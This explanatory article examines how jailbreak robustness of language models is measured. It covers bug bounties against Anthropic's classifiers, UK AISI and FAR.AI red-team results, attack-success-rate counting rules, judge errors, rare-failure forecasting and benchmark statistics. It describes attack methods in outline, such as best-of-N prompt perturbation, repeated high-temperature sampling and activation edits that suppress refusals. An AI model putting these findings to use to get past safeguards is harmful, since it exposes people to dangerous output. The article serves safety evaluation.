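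Sharma and colleagues estimated that participants spent a total of 3,242 to 7,417 hours on the bounty (90 percent interval). They based the estimate on usage logs calibrated against participants' self-reported hours, and they warn that the self-reports may make the estimate too high. When they required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no bounty report contained answers to more than five of the ten questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports.

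One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was an implementation error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged harmful content. Sharma and colleagues did not count this as a universal jailbreak, because the classifier itself had worked. That is reasonable in a test of classifiers, but an attacker would still have received the text.

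In the demonstration, nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did so on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, because the borderline one needed parts of the answer in the prompt for the last question and substantial changes for some others. If the four successes had arrived at a constant rate over the week, the chance of all four falling in the last two days would be (2/7)^4, or about 0.7 percent. The rate rose partly because the questions formed a series of levels, so participants built on earlier progress, and the prizes may also have drawn in more effort from the third day.

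The bounty might not have ended in a break even if it had gone on longer, because it differed from the demonstration in other ways. The bounty's participants attacked a system that refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai, far too much for a usable product, and a filter that blocks so much is harder to get past. Anthropic had since built a version that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, although it does not specify in its account which version ran in the demonstration. The demonstration also covered a narrower subject and gave faster feedback. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in a real product it could have watched for suspicious users and updated them. The published results do not show how much each difference contributed.

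*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) reports that in more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming against a newer version of the defence, no attack got all eight target questions answered in as much detail as an undefended model gives. The newer version may well be stronger, but this result is not enough to show it. If participants in the 2025 demonstration spread their effort evenly, they had put in about 2,600 hours against the earlier version before anyone got all eight questions answered.

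### Fixed attacks and adaptive attacks

Anthropic also tested its improved classifiers automatically, with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts. It reports that these succeeded 86 percent of the time against Claude alone and 4.4 percent of the time with the classifiers. Sharma and colleagues add that no single way of transforming the prompts got answers to all ten target questions. Yet within a week of publication, a participant in the demonstration found a universal jailbreak.

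Part of the explanation may be that a person can adapt when a prompt is blocked, while a fixed list of prompts cannot. Sharma and colleagues acknowledged this limit when they replayed prompts from the bounty against a newer system. They cautioned that the results might not be representative, because the participants had not been aiming at that system.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr and colleagues, tests a range of defences, some meant to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injections (instructions that an attacker hides in material an AI system will read). Developers had typically tested these defences on fixed sets of attacks, or with weak automated searches that took no account of how the defence worked, and most of the defences had looked close to unbreakable. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, using both automated search and human testers, and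 most of the defences then failed most of the time.

The title refers to the fact that a defender has to commit to a design, which an attacker can then study before choosing what to do. A good score against last year's attacks therefore mainly shows that those attacks no longer work. The adaptive results show what a determined attacker with time and resources can achieve, but most people who misuse a chatbot will not make that much effort.

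### UK AISI's times to a universal jailbreak

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares how long its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak in two leading systems released six months apart. For the first, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness that unlocked answers about biological misuse. Unlocking such answers in the second took more than 7 hours of expert effort and a new jailbreak. UK AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested.

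The 7-hour time is about 42 times the 10-minute one, but each appears to come from a single campaign. Under the constant-rate model, two such times for equally hard systems would be within a factor of 39 of each other 95 percent of the time, so the observed gap is only slightly larger than chance would usually produce. The techniques used are stronger evidence of improvement, because a public technique was enough to break the first system while the second required a new one.

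Computer Weekly reported that the time needed to find a jailbreak had risen "from minutes to several hours across multiple model generations", which overgeneralises from two systems and one subject. AISI stresses that progress is uneven. Some recent systems still fell to basic, widely available jailbreaks, and some answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a presentation of UK AISI's work, gives 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

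The time taken to find a universal jailbreak measures how much skilled work one team needed to find one technique against one version of a system. It does not show how many other techniques exist. It is also a poor guide to how long a second attacker would need, because they can reuse a finished jailbreak without repeating the 7 hours of work. AISI expects a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack. It also cautions that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because the answers might be inaccurate or too hard for a novice to use.

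In February 2026, UK AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If a program can do most of the searching, the hours an expert spends no longer measure the whole effort needed to find a jailbreak.

Only a rough figure is public for how long it took to jailbreak GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's 2026 model. According to *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, an article by the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI's system card states that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of pre-launch testing, some of them within hours. The jailbreaks kept working throughout long agentic tasks, and the model seemed to keep its skill on public hacking benchmarks. OpenAI says it reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks. The reported time leaves out how many people worked on each jailbreak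 and how much they already knew about the model's safeguards from earlier rounds.

### How the searchers change the finding

However, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a press release from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, reports that another test found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5 in any area it covered, including hacking. The same method found 448 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and 249 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

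The two findings on GPT-5.6 Sol are compatible. FAR.AI combined techniques from a list of more than 60 public ones and ran 1,500 attacks on each model. UK AISI's experts develop new techniques when the public ones fail. UK AISI also tested the model before launch, and OpenAI had presumably mitigated the attacks it found by the time FAR.AI ran its own. FAR.AI's result is good evidence that combinations of known techniques rarely or never break the model broadly, but it does not rule out that a new technique could.

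FAR.AI's figures also show how much human guidance matters. Of its 1,500 attacks on each model, a program assembled 1,000 at random and experts guided the other 500. On Grok 4.5, the random attacks produced 63 universal jailbreaks (about 6 percent) and the expert-guided ones produced 385 (77 percent). On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the counts were 18 (about 2 percent) and 231 (about 46 percent). A tester who used only the random search would have greatly underestimated how often someone who knew how to combine techniques could break Gemini.

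The survey by Feffer and colleagues found that red-teaming exercises differ in their purpose, in what they test, in the people, resources and methods they use, and in the decisions they inform. Each of these can change the result. A team of chemists may recognise a dangerous answer that programmers would miss, while the programmers may be better at getting around a filter. Testers told to find a universal jailbreak will put less effort into finding single serious failures. A team with access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) can remove its trained refusals and switch off separate filters with few resources, as AISI notes. Further rounds let testers build on what they have learned, but if the developer fixes each exploit between rounds, the testers are attacking a different system each time.

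### "Bypassed in 30 minutes"

A security company could truthfully announce that it bypassed a new model's safeguards in 30 minutes and still give a misleading idea of how easy the model is to break. Suppose 50 teams attack the model on launch day, and each would need 20 hours on average, with a chance of success that stays constant over time. The chance that at least one of them succeeds within half an hour is 1 − e^(−50 × 0.5/20), or about 71 percent. That team has a result to announce while the others probably stay silent, so the public sees the fastest time and may mistake it for a typical one.

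The headline also leaves out most of what a reader would need to judge the break:

- **The target.** The company may have got one mildly improper answer or unlocked a whole class of dangerous ones.
- **The preparation.** The 30 minutes may not include weeks spent developing the technique on other models.
- **The effort.** One person might have made ten attempts in that time, or a program might have made ten thousand.
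- **The configuration.** The company may have attacked the public app with all its filters, or a version for developers with fewer of them.
- **The judging.** Somebody decided that the output was harmful, and may not have checked whether it was correct or already easy to find.
- **The replay.** The exploit may have worked once and never again.

Headlines about clean results can also mislead. FAR.AI announced in a press release that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "did not fail once", but it counted an attack as a universal jailbreak only if the attack succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. An attack that succeeded on seven requests out of ten would not have counted as a failure.

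## Attack success rates: what is counted, and by whom

FAR.AI's three-quarters rule is one way to turn many attacks into a single result. Researchers more often report an attack success rate, which despite its name is usually the share of goals achieved, not the share of attacks that worked. A goal is a harmful request, such as one for help with a phishing website. An attack method may get hundreds of tries at a goal and score a full success if only one works.

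In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues compare an attack success rate to the survival rate in a clinical trial. Researchers count what happened to the patients in the trial, but doctors want an estimate for everyone else who might take the drug. An attack success rate likewise estimates something wider than the attacks in the test, which a threat model defines. The threat model specifies a success criterion (which outputs count as failures of the system), a distribution of goals (which harmful requests attackers bring, and how often), and the conditions (what attackers know, which techniques and settings they can use, and how many tries they get). Together these define α, the probability that an attack under those conditions achieves a goal drawn at random from that distribution.

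A test can only estimate α, the true attack success rate, because it uses a judge in place of the success criterion and a list of prompts in place of the prompt distribution. Either can be a poor substitute. If two studies define α differently, comparing their rates is like comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another, and a larger sample does not make the rates comparable.

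### One try or the best of 392

If each try at a goal succeeds independently with probability p, all K tries fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p = 0.01 and K = 392, that is 0.98.

In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 0.89 for their own attack method and 0.31 for an established one, both on Llama 2 13B. Their method samples answers under many different settings, such as temperatures. They drew eight answers under each of 49 settings, or 392 per request, and a scoring model picked the most promising answer for the judge. The established method spends 500 steps optimising a string of text to add to the request, but Huang and colleagues sampled only one answer at the end. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that the two rates estimate different quantities and cannot show which method is better. They suggest giving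 the established method 392 tries too, using strings it produced during the optimisation. The Llama 2 models are old, and these figures illustrate a counting problem rather than how well current models resist attacks.

Chouldechova and colleagues then reran the experiment with 49 answers per request under every setting. On Llama 2 13B, the one-try rate stayed at about 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 rate rose with the temperature. Raising the temperature lowered the chance of success for many requests, but for others it increased the chance from practically zero to slightly above zero.

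If 20 requests out of 100 always succeed and the other 80 never do, the one-try rate is 20 percent, and the share of requests that have succeeded at least once is still 20 percent after 49 tries. If each of the 100 requests succeeds one time in five, the one-try rate is also 20 percent, but after 49 tries practically every request has succeeded at least once. An average one-try rate is therefore not enough to calculate a best-of-K rate, because the formula needs p for each request separately.

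Repeated sampling is a strong attack by itself. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods, counting each method's best result in about 50 tries but giving the plain requests only one. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the plain requests 50 tries each on Llama 2 7B, at a very high temperature, 83 percent of the requests succeeded. The best jailbreak in Chu and colleagues' comparison had reached 88 percent on that model, and most of the others less than 60. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 83 and 88 means little. But some of the apparent power of the sophisticated techniques may have come from asking 50 times.

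Researchers use at least five counting rules, all under the name "attack success rate":

| Rule | What the rate measures | What raises it without a better attack |
|---|---|---|
| One try | How often a single sampled answer succeeds | Nothing |
| Best of K answers | How often at least one of K answers to the same prompt succeeds | More answers |
| Best of several settings or rewordings | How often at least one variant succeeds, which may be a different one for each goal | More variants |
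| Best single exploit, new goals | How often the most successful exploit works on goals its developers had not used | More exploits to choose from |
| Best single exploit, same goals | How often the most successful exploit works on the goals its developers tuned it on | More exploits, and closer tuning to those goals |

The labels are not a reliable guide to the counting rule, since two well-known papers use "Top-1" for different rows of this table. The appropriate rule depends on the attacker. Counting a single try is close to what an ordinary user does, while counting the best of K tries suits an attacker who can automate the requests and recognise a good answer.

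### Requests that were never harmful

The choice of prompts can distort a success rate before any attack begins. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests that were supposed to violate the usage policies of large AI providers. Depending on the model, 31 to 52 percent succeeded on the first try without a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were innocent, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten on political activities, they thought one clearly violated OpenAI's policy at the time, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable. Several only asked whether the model could do something. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates of over 80 percent in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and presented them as successes against an explicit ban.

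If a list contains blatant requests about hate speech and mild ones about adult content, the attack success rates for the two topics will differ even if the system is equally strict on both. Researchers seldom try to match the difficulty of requests across topics. Comparing topics makes more sense when the requests come from real use, because a difference then shows which kind of harmful request the system answers more often.

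### How a judge's errors change the rate

A judge can miss a real success or count a failed attack as one. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of real successes that the judge recognises. Let FPR, the false positive rate, be the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. With one try per goal, a share α of the tries really succeed and a share 1 − α fail, so on average the test will report

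expected rate = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α).

Suppose an attack's true success rate is 1 percent, and the judge recognizes 90 percent of real successes but also counts 5 percent of failures as successes. In 10,000 attempts, the judge would count 90 of the 100 real successes and 495 of the 9,900 failures. The reported rate would be 5.85 percent, almost six times the true rate, and about 85 percent of the counted successes would be failures. The problem gets worse as safeguards improve, because there are fewer real successes to find and more failures to misjudge.

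Solving the formula for α gives (rate − FPR)/(TPR − FPR), which recovers the 1 percent. But this requires knowing the judge's error rates very precisely. Assuming an FPR of 4 percent would give an estimate of about 2.2 percent for the true rate, and assuming 6 percent would give a negative number.

Using the same judge for every system does not make the results comparable, even if the judge is equally accurate on all of them. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time on both of two systems and the judge is right about 80 percent of the answers from each, yet the expected measured success rates are 60 and 46 percent. This would happen if the judge caught 90 percent of successes and counted 30 percent of failures as successes on the first system, but caught 76 percent of successes and counted 16 percent of failures as successes on the second. They also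 cite a jailbreak that a rule-based judge scored as working on 24 percent of requests to Claude Haiku and 40 percent of those to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64 and 36 percent, which reversed the order of the two models.

The formula covers one try per goal. When researchers count the best of K tries, false alarms accumulate as real successes do. If every attack failed, and a judge with an FPR of 5 percent made its errors independently, the judge would still flag at least one of 50 answers for 92 percent of goals (1 − 0.95^50). Real judging errors tend to cluster on certain kinds of answer, so the inflation would probably be smaller, but measuring a best-of-50 rate still requires a much better judge than measuring a one-try rate.

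### Eight judges, one set of answers

In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) measured how much the success rate depends on the judge by varying only the judge. They used an optimised string of text to attack Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B on 520 harmful requests, then passed the 1,040 answers to eight automated judges common in research. One looks for refusal phrases, three are classifiers, and four prompt GPT-4o to assess the answer. The first author also labelled every answer by hand. By those labels, 4.2 percent of attacks succeeded on Llama 2 and 5.0 percent on Llama 3. The automated judges gave rates from 1.9 to 7.7 percent.

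All eight judges agreed on 928 of the answers and counted only ten of those as successes. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 answers labelled as successes by hand.

A judge can also produce a plausible overall rate while judging individual answers very poorly. OpenAI's moderation classifier missed 35 of the 48 answers that the human labelled as successes and flagged 45 others. These errors nearly cancel, so its combined rate was 5.6 percent, not far from the human's 4.6 percent. The classifier receives only the answer, without the request. Most of the Llama 3 answers it wrongly flagged were refusals, typically of requests about bombs or other weapons, and Wan and colleagues think the mention of bombs triggered the flags.

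These errors made Llama 3 look more than twice as vulnerable as Llama 2, at 7.7 percent compared with 3.5 percent. The HarmBench classifier gave the opposite order, with 1.9 percent for Llama 3 and 4.4 percent for Llama 2, mainly because it missed many of Llama 3's answers to requests for misinformation. The difference under HarmBench was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but a paper reporting only one classifier's results could still have named either model as the safer one, depending on the classifier.

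The success rate also depends on the cutoff. One of the GPT-4o judges scored harm from 1 to 5. Its scores gave a success rate of 4.6 percent when 3 and above counted as a success, and 1.3 percent when only 5 counted, which is the cutoff some papers use.

Judges can disagree about whether an attack succeeded without any of them being wrong. When asked for fake news, Llama 3 wrote an absurd story about pirates demanding their victim's underwear. Two judges flagged it for violence, and two others treated it as a parody. The model did roughly what the request asked, but nobody would have believed the story. The attack succeeded if the criterion is compliance, but not if the output must have a plausible harmful consequence, and researchers often don't specify which criterion they use. Of 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 66 reported attack success rates, but only five developed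 their own definition of harm and 23 gave none.

One person made the hand labels and could not always check whether a claim was false, so the labels are a reference point that may itself be wrong. Larger differences held across judges. All eight gave an attack that edits the model's internal activity to suppress refusals a higher success rate than the optimised text, by 58 to 91 percentage points. Rates like these can distinguish an attack that nearly always works from one that rarely does, but the difference between a 4 percent rate and a 5 percent rate may be due only to the choice of judge.

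### More attempts, more successes

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tested an attack that repeats a request, changing it at random before each attempt, and counts a success if any version works. They tried it on text, images and audio. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that the share of requests for which this attack succeeds grows predictably with the number of attempts. The growth is slower than it would be if every request had the same average chance of success on each attempt, because the easiest requests succeed first and those that remain have a lower chance.

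Random changes are not even necessary. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small open models, unaltered, and sampled 10,000 answers to each at a temperature of one. They compared the results with a single answer at temperature zero:

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one in 10,000 |
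|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The four larger models look almost equally safe on one try, but their attack success rates differ widely after 10,000. Most of the requests that a one-try test would have recorded as safe on Llama 3.1 8B had a small but nonzero probability of failure.

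If the judge wrongly flagged just one harmless answer in 10,000, at random, about 63 percent of requests would show at least one "harmful" answer even if the model never gave one. Olmo's figure was 17.9 percent, so false alarms were probably rarer than one in 10,000, at least on Olmo's answers, but Angell and colleagues acknowledge that errors by the judge could affect their estimates.

Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues also tested a shortcut called importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more readily, sample from this unsafe version, and then weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give an answer, that answer counts as one thousandth of an answer. The weighted average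 estimates the original model's probability of giving a harmful answer. This method matched direct sampling with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* used importance sampling on small models to search for inputs that produce a rare output, whereas Angell and colleagues keep the input fixed. Their method requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers of commercial systems rarely have.

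The more efficient estimates made it possible to check how much the wording of a request matters. Another model wrote 25 ordinary paraphrases of each request, with no attempt at a jailbreak. For one question about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19 percent with the worst paraphrase. Across the set, rewording often changed the probability by several orders of magnitude. A precise estimate for one wording may therefore be a poor guide to how the model will answer the next person who asks for the same thing.

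A search can also use its tries more efficiently. In *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026) observe that when a model answers the same prompt repeatedly, most of the answers are near-copies of the same refusal. Their program begins many short partial answers, drops similar or unpromising ones, and completes the rest. It reached success rates similar to those of large-scale random sampling with 8 to 29 percent of the computation. When all methods could return only a limited number of answers, it outperformed random sampling and another diversity method by 26 to 40 percent on average.

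The answers the program returns are selected from a much larger pool, so they are not K independent tries, and the formula cannot convert the program's success rate into a probability per ordinary answer. A fair comparison with random sampling has to count the computing each method used as well as the answers it produced.

### From a small test to a large deployment

Developers test a model on thousands of prompts and then release it to people who will send billions. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare behaviors* points out that a technique could fail thousands of times in testing and still work at least once in a million real attempts. Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried to predict these rare successes from tests in which none had yet occurred.

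Jones and colleagues first estimate each test prompt's elicitation probability p(x), the chance that a sampled answer to prompt x shows a particular behaviour. This is more informative than a pass or a fail, because it distinguishes a prompt that fails once in 1,000 answers from one that fails once in a billion. They then convert each probability into a score, −log(−log p(x)). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reason to expect the highest scores to rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of prompts expected in deployment.

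Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−8, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−4. The exponent halves, from −8 to −4, when the number of prompts grows tenfold. If that pattern continues, the forecast is 10^−2 for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 10^−1 for the worst of 100,000. The developer would therefore expect 100,000 prompts to include one that works one time in ten, although the worst prompt in the test worked only once in 10,000 tries.

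The same line gives the share of prompts whose probability of producing a harmful answer, p, exceeds a threshold. It also gives the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each prompt once. That chance is 1 minus the product of all the (1 − p) terms, which is the best-of-K formula with a different p for each try. It can be high even if no single prompt is likely to work.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on Claude models from 2024, with machine-written requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 86 percent of the time. Across tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts and deployments of 10,000 to 90,000, the share was 72 percent. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, because they falsely reassure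 the developer. The method's forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that assumes the scores follow a normal distribution.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation but misses every other way of conveying the same information. A smaller check on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled whole answers and looked for a keyword. In that check, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would work more than half the time in 75 percent of cases. The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being switched off, with an average error of 0.05 in the predicted probability.

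The forecasts assume that users in deployment send more prompts of the same kind as those in the test. Jones and colleagues did not study users whose habits change or attackers who adapt, and their simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests. A fit to ten points also depends heavily on which prompts happened to be in the test.

Angell and colleagues repeated the exercise with their own estimates of harm, which do not depend on one chosen sentence. They used 30 percent of their 7,725 paraphrases to predict the worst case among the remaining 70 percent, and the predictions were close. But this was about as favourable a test as the method could have, because they divided the paraphrases at random and versions of the same questions were almost certainly in both parts.

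Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, later tested forecasts on messages that people had sent to chatbots and that a public dataset marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven open models they tried, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, they used 250 prompts to predict the highest probability among 2,050 others, and the prediction was about 60 times too low.

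Their analysis separates several sources of error. A forecast based on ten data points tends to be too high through chance alone, which agrees with the slight overestimates in the original study. The forecast is also too low if the highest scores rise faster than a straight line, and too high if they rise more slowly. The most serious error arises when deployment contains a rare kind of prompt that the test lacked. In one of their experiments, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32 percent of the prompts were optimised attacks. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, so the forecast was based only on milder prompts, but a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one.

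Schwarzer and Niekum argue that no method can forecast a model's behaviour on rare prompts if its scores on common prompts carry little information about them. They propose training the model so that the line used for forecasting fits its scores. In the password experiment, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and also lowered the highest probability of a leak. But the training requires large sets of prompts that already include the rare kind, and they warn that a model trained to lower a risk score may do so without becoming safer. A jailbreak invented after the model's release is a new kind of prompt, so a forecast based on earlier prompts could miss it entirely.

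## How much evidence a break or a clean result carries

The meaning of one test result depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the method produces that result on an unsafe system divided by the probability that it produces the same result on an acceptable one. Multiplying the prior odds that the system is unsafe by this ratio gives the odds after the test. An attack success rate alone is not enough to show what the result means for the system under test.

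Let q1 be the chance that a red-teaming procedure breaks an unsafe system, and q0 the chance that it breaks an acceptable one. The likelihood ratio of a break is q1/q0. Suppose a procedure breaks 90 percent of unsafe systems and 10 percent of acceptable ones. The ratio is then 0.9/0.1 = 9. Testers who tried it on 100 systems of each kind would break 90 unsafe systems and 10 acceptable ones, so 90 percent of the broken systems would be unsafe. If another procedure breaks 90 percent of unsafe systems and 85 percent of acceptable ones, its ratio is 0.9/0.85, or about 1.06. It would break 175 of the same 200 systems, and 90 of those, or 51 percent, would be unsafe, barely more than the 50 percent among all the systems tested.

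A break is therefore weak evidence about a system if the procedure breaks nearly every system. The developer still has to fix the vulnerability, because an attacker can exploit it whatever the ratio is. An attack success rate gives only q1, and Kaur argues that this makes it the wrong measure of how much a red-teaming procedure can reveal.

A clean result, meaning a test that ends with no break found, multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by (1 − q1)/(1 − q0), so a value below 1 counts in the system's favour. For the two procedures above, a clean result divides those odds by 9 and by 1.5 respectively. The two outcomes of a test can differ in how informative they are. If a very strong team broke 99.9 percent of unsafe systems and 90 percent of acceptable ones, a break would multiply the odds by only 1.11, but a clean result would divide them by 100. UK AISI may be in roughly this position,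 since it has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. If so, failing to find one would be much stronger evidence than finding another.

All this depends on what "acceptable" means. If an acceptable system can never give a particular output, q0 is zero apart from checking errors, and one confirmed break is close to decisive. Kaur treats whether the system can produce the output at all as a separate question. If the checking procedure wrongly confirms a break with probability ε, a reproduced break has a likelihood ratio of about 1/ε, or 100 if ε is 1 percent. A clean result has a ratio near 1 however many prompts the testers tried, because a rare output would probably not have appeared anyway. The argument that one counterexample is enough is therefore sound for this question, but it requires a good judge. *Agentic Security* (2026) estimates that the phrase-matching scorers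 in most red-teaming tools flag 90 percent of real successes and 30 percent of harmless answers, so a positive verdict only triples the odds that a break is real.

### Zero failures in 520 prompts

AdvBench, a widely used public benchmark, contains 520 harmful requests. Suppose a system receives each request once and never fails. If its true failure rate on such requests is p, and the trials are independent, the chance of this clean result is (1 − p)^520. The 95 percent upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5 percent, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/520), or 0.57 percent, about one failure in 174 requests. The rule of three approximates the bound as 3/n for n trials without a failure, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Here it gives 3/520, or 0.58 percent. Kaur credits the formal version of the rule to a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who asked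 what doctors can conclude when no patient in a trial has come to harm.

Many failure rates below the bound would still worry a developer. A system with a true failure rate of 0.1 percent would pass all 520 prompts 59.4 percent of the time, yet fail about 1,000 times in a million similar requests. Kaur calls such a pass false certification. The table gives the probability of false certification at three failure rates and the number of prompts a tester would need for stronger conclusions. The last two columns compare an unsafe system with an acceptable one that fails half as often.

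| Failure rate of the unsafe system | Chance that it passes 520 prompts | Prompts needed to cut that chance below 5% | Prompts for a clean result to divide the odds by 10 | Prompts for a clean result to divide the odds by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (10^−2) | 0.5% | 299 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% (10^−3) | 59.4% | 2,995 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% (10^−4) | 94.9% | 29,956 | 46,049 | 92,097 |

When failures are ten times rarer, the test has to be about ten times larger. The largest of the eight public benchmarks that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, which is enough for every column at a failure rate of 1 percent but for none at 0.1 percent or below.

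Keeping false certification below 5 percent is a weaker standard than it sounds, because it ignores how often an acceptable system would pass. In a test of 299 prompts, a system that fails on 1 percent of prompts gets a clean result 5 percent of the time, while one that fails on 0.5 percent gets a clean result only 22 percent of the time. A clean result therefore divides the odds that the system is the worse of the two by about 4.5. It would divide them by 20 only if the better system always passed.

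The right standard depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If releasing an unsafe system is L times as bad as needlessly delaying an acceptable one, release makes sense once the odds that the system is unsafe have fallen to 1/L. The last column of the table applies to a regulator who starts from even odds and sets L at 100.

These sample sizes have a practical drawback that Kaur does not dwell on. An acceptable system with a failure rate of 0.5 percent would get through 915 prompts without a failure only about 1 percent of the time. A test that allows no failures would therefore reject almost every acceptable system, unless its failure rate was far below 0.5 percent. It makes more sense to count the failures and compare the total with the number expected from each system, which is about 9 for the unsafe one and between 4 and 5 for the acceptable one.

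Showing that a new model is safer than the last is even harder. Testers need about 3,679 prompts for each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. Kaur puts the chance at 22.6 percent with AdvBench's 520 prompts.

The bound of 0.57 percent also covers only requests like those in the benchmark. Kaur compared the wording of AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real questions that people had asked chatbots. On a common measure of shared vocabulary, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the real questions. A perfect score on one kind of input places no limit on failures on the other without a further assumption connecting the two. The real questions came from ordinary use, so the comparison does not show how closely the benchmarks resemble what attackers send.

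### Whether one failure outweighs a clean result

Kaur's preprint, released in July 2026 by the research laboratory of the security company APIsec, argues against the view that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless. It claims that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a failure. With 520 prompts and an acceptable failure rate half the unsafe one, the two carry equal weight when the unsafe rate is about 0.133 percent. The clean result is stronger evidence than one failure above that rate, and weaker below it.

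The likelihood ratio of a clean result is [(1 − pu)/(1 − ps)]^n, where pu is the unsafe rate, ps the acceptable rate and n the number of prompts. For exactly one failure, the ratio is (pu/ps) × [(1 − pu)/(1 − ps)]^(n−1). With ps at half of pu and n at 520, these formulas give:

| Unsafe rate | Effect of no failures on the odds | Effect of one failure on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.03 times lower | 1.95 times higher |
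| 0.1% | 1.30 times lower | 1.54 times higher |
| 0.133% | 1.41 times lower | 1.41 times higher |
| 0.267% | 2.0 times lower | No change |
| 1% | 13.7 times lower | 6.8 times lower |

The calculations agree with Kaur's, but in the last two rows a single failure is also evidence that the system is acceptable. At an unsafe rate of 1 percent, 520 prompts should produce about five failures from an unsafe system and between two and three from an acceptable one, so a single failure is fewer than either would usually produce and fits the acceptable system better. Kaur acknowledges this change of direction, yet the preprint's introduction still presents the clean result at 1 percent as carrying 1.4 times the evidence of an observed harm. A clean result outweighs a failure that points the other way only when the unsafe rate is between about 0.133 and 0.267 percent.

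The comparison also concerns one failure among 520 prompts that the testers fixed in advance. But in a search, testers choose each attempt because it looks promising, so the weight of a break at the end is q1/q0 for the whole search. A company therefore cannot use Kaur's crossing point to argue that its clean benchmark outweighs a jailbreak that a red team found.

Kaur assumed the failure rates, drawing on published estimates, and describes them as "defensible rather than authoritative". Large errors in them would not change the conclusion that a few hundred prompts can be enough at a rate of 1 percent but not at 0.01 percent. However, nobody usually knows whether a given category of harm has a rate of 1 percent or 0.01 percent.

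### A hundred probes can be one trial

The number of trials, n, is easy to miscount in red-teaming. Suppose an expert sends 100 prompts, each chosen in light of the previous answer, and never breaks the system. Counting these as 100 independent trials would put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 3 percent. But if the expert's first idea was poor, most of the later prompts may have been poor for the same reason. Kaur therefore counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial has to start over with a different tester or random seed and carry nothing over from the first.

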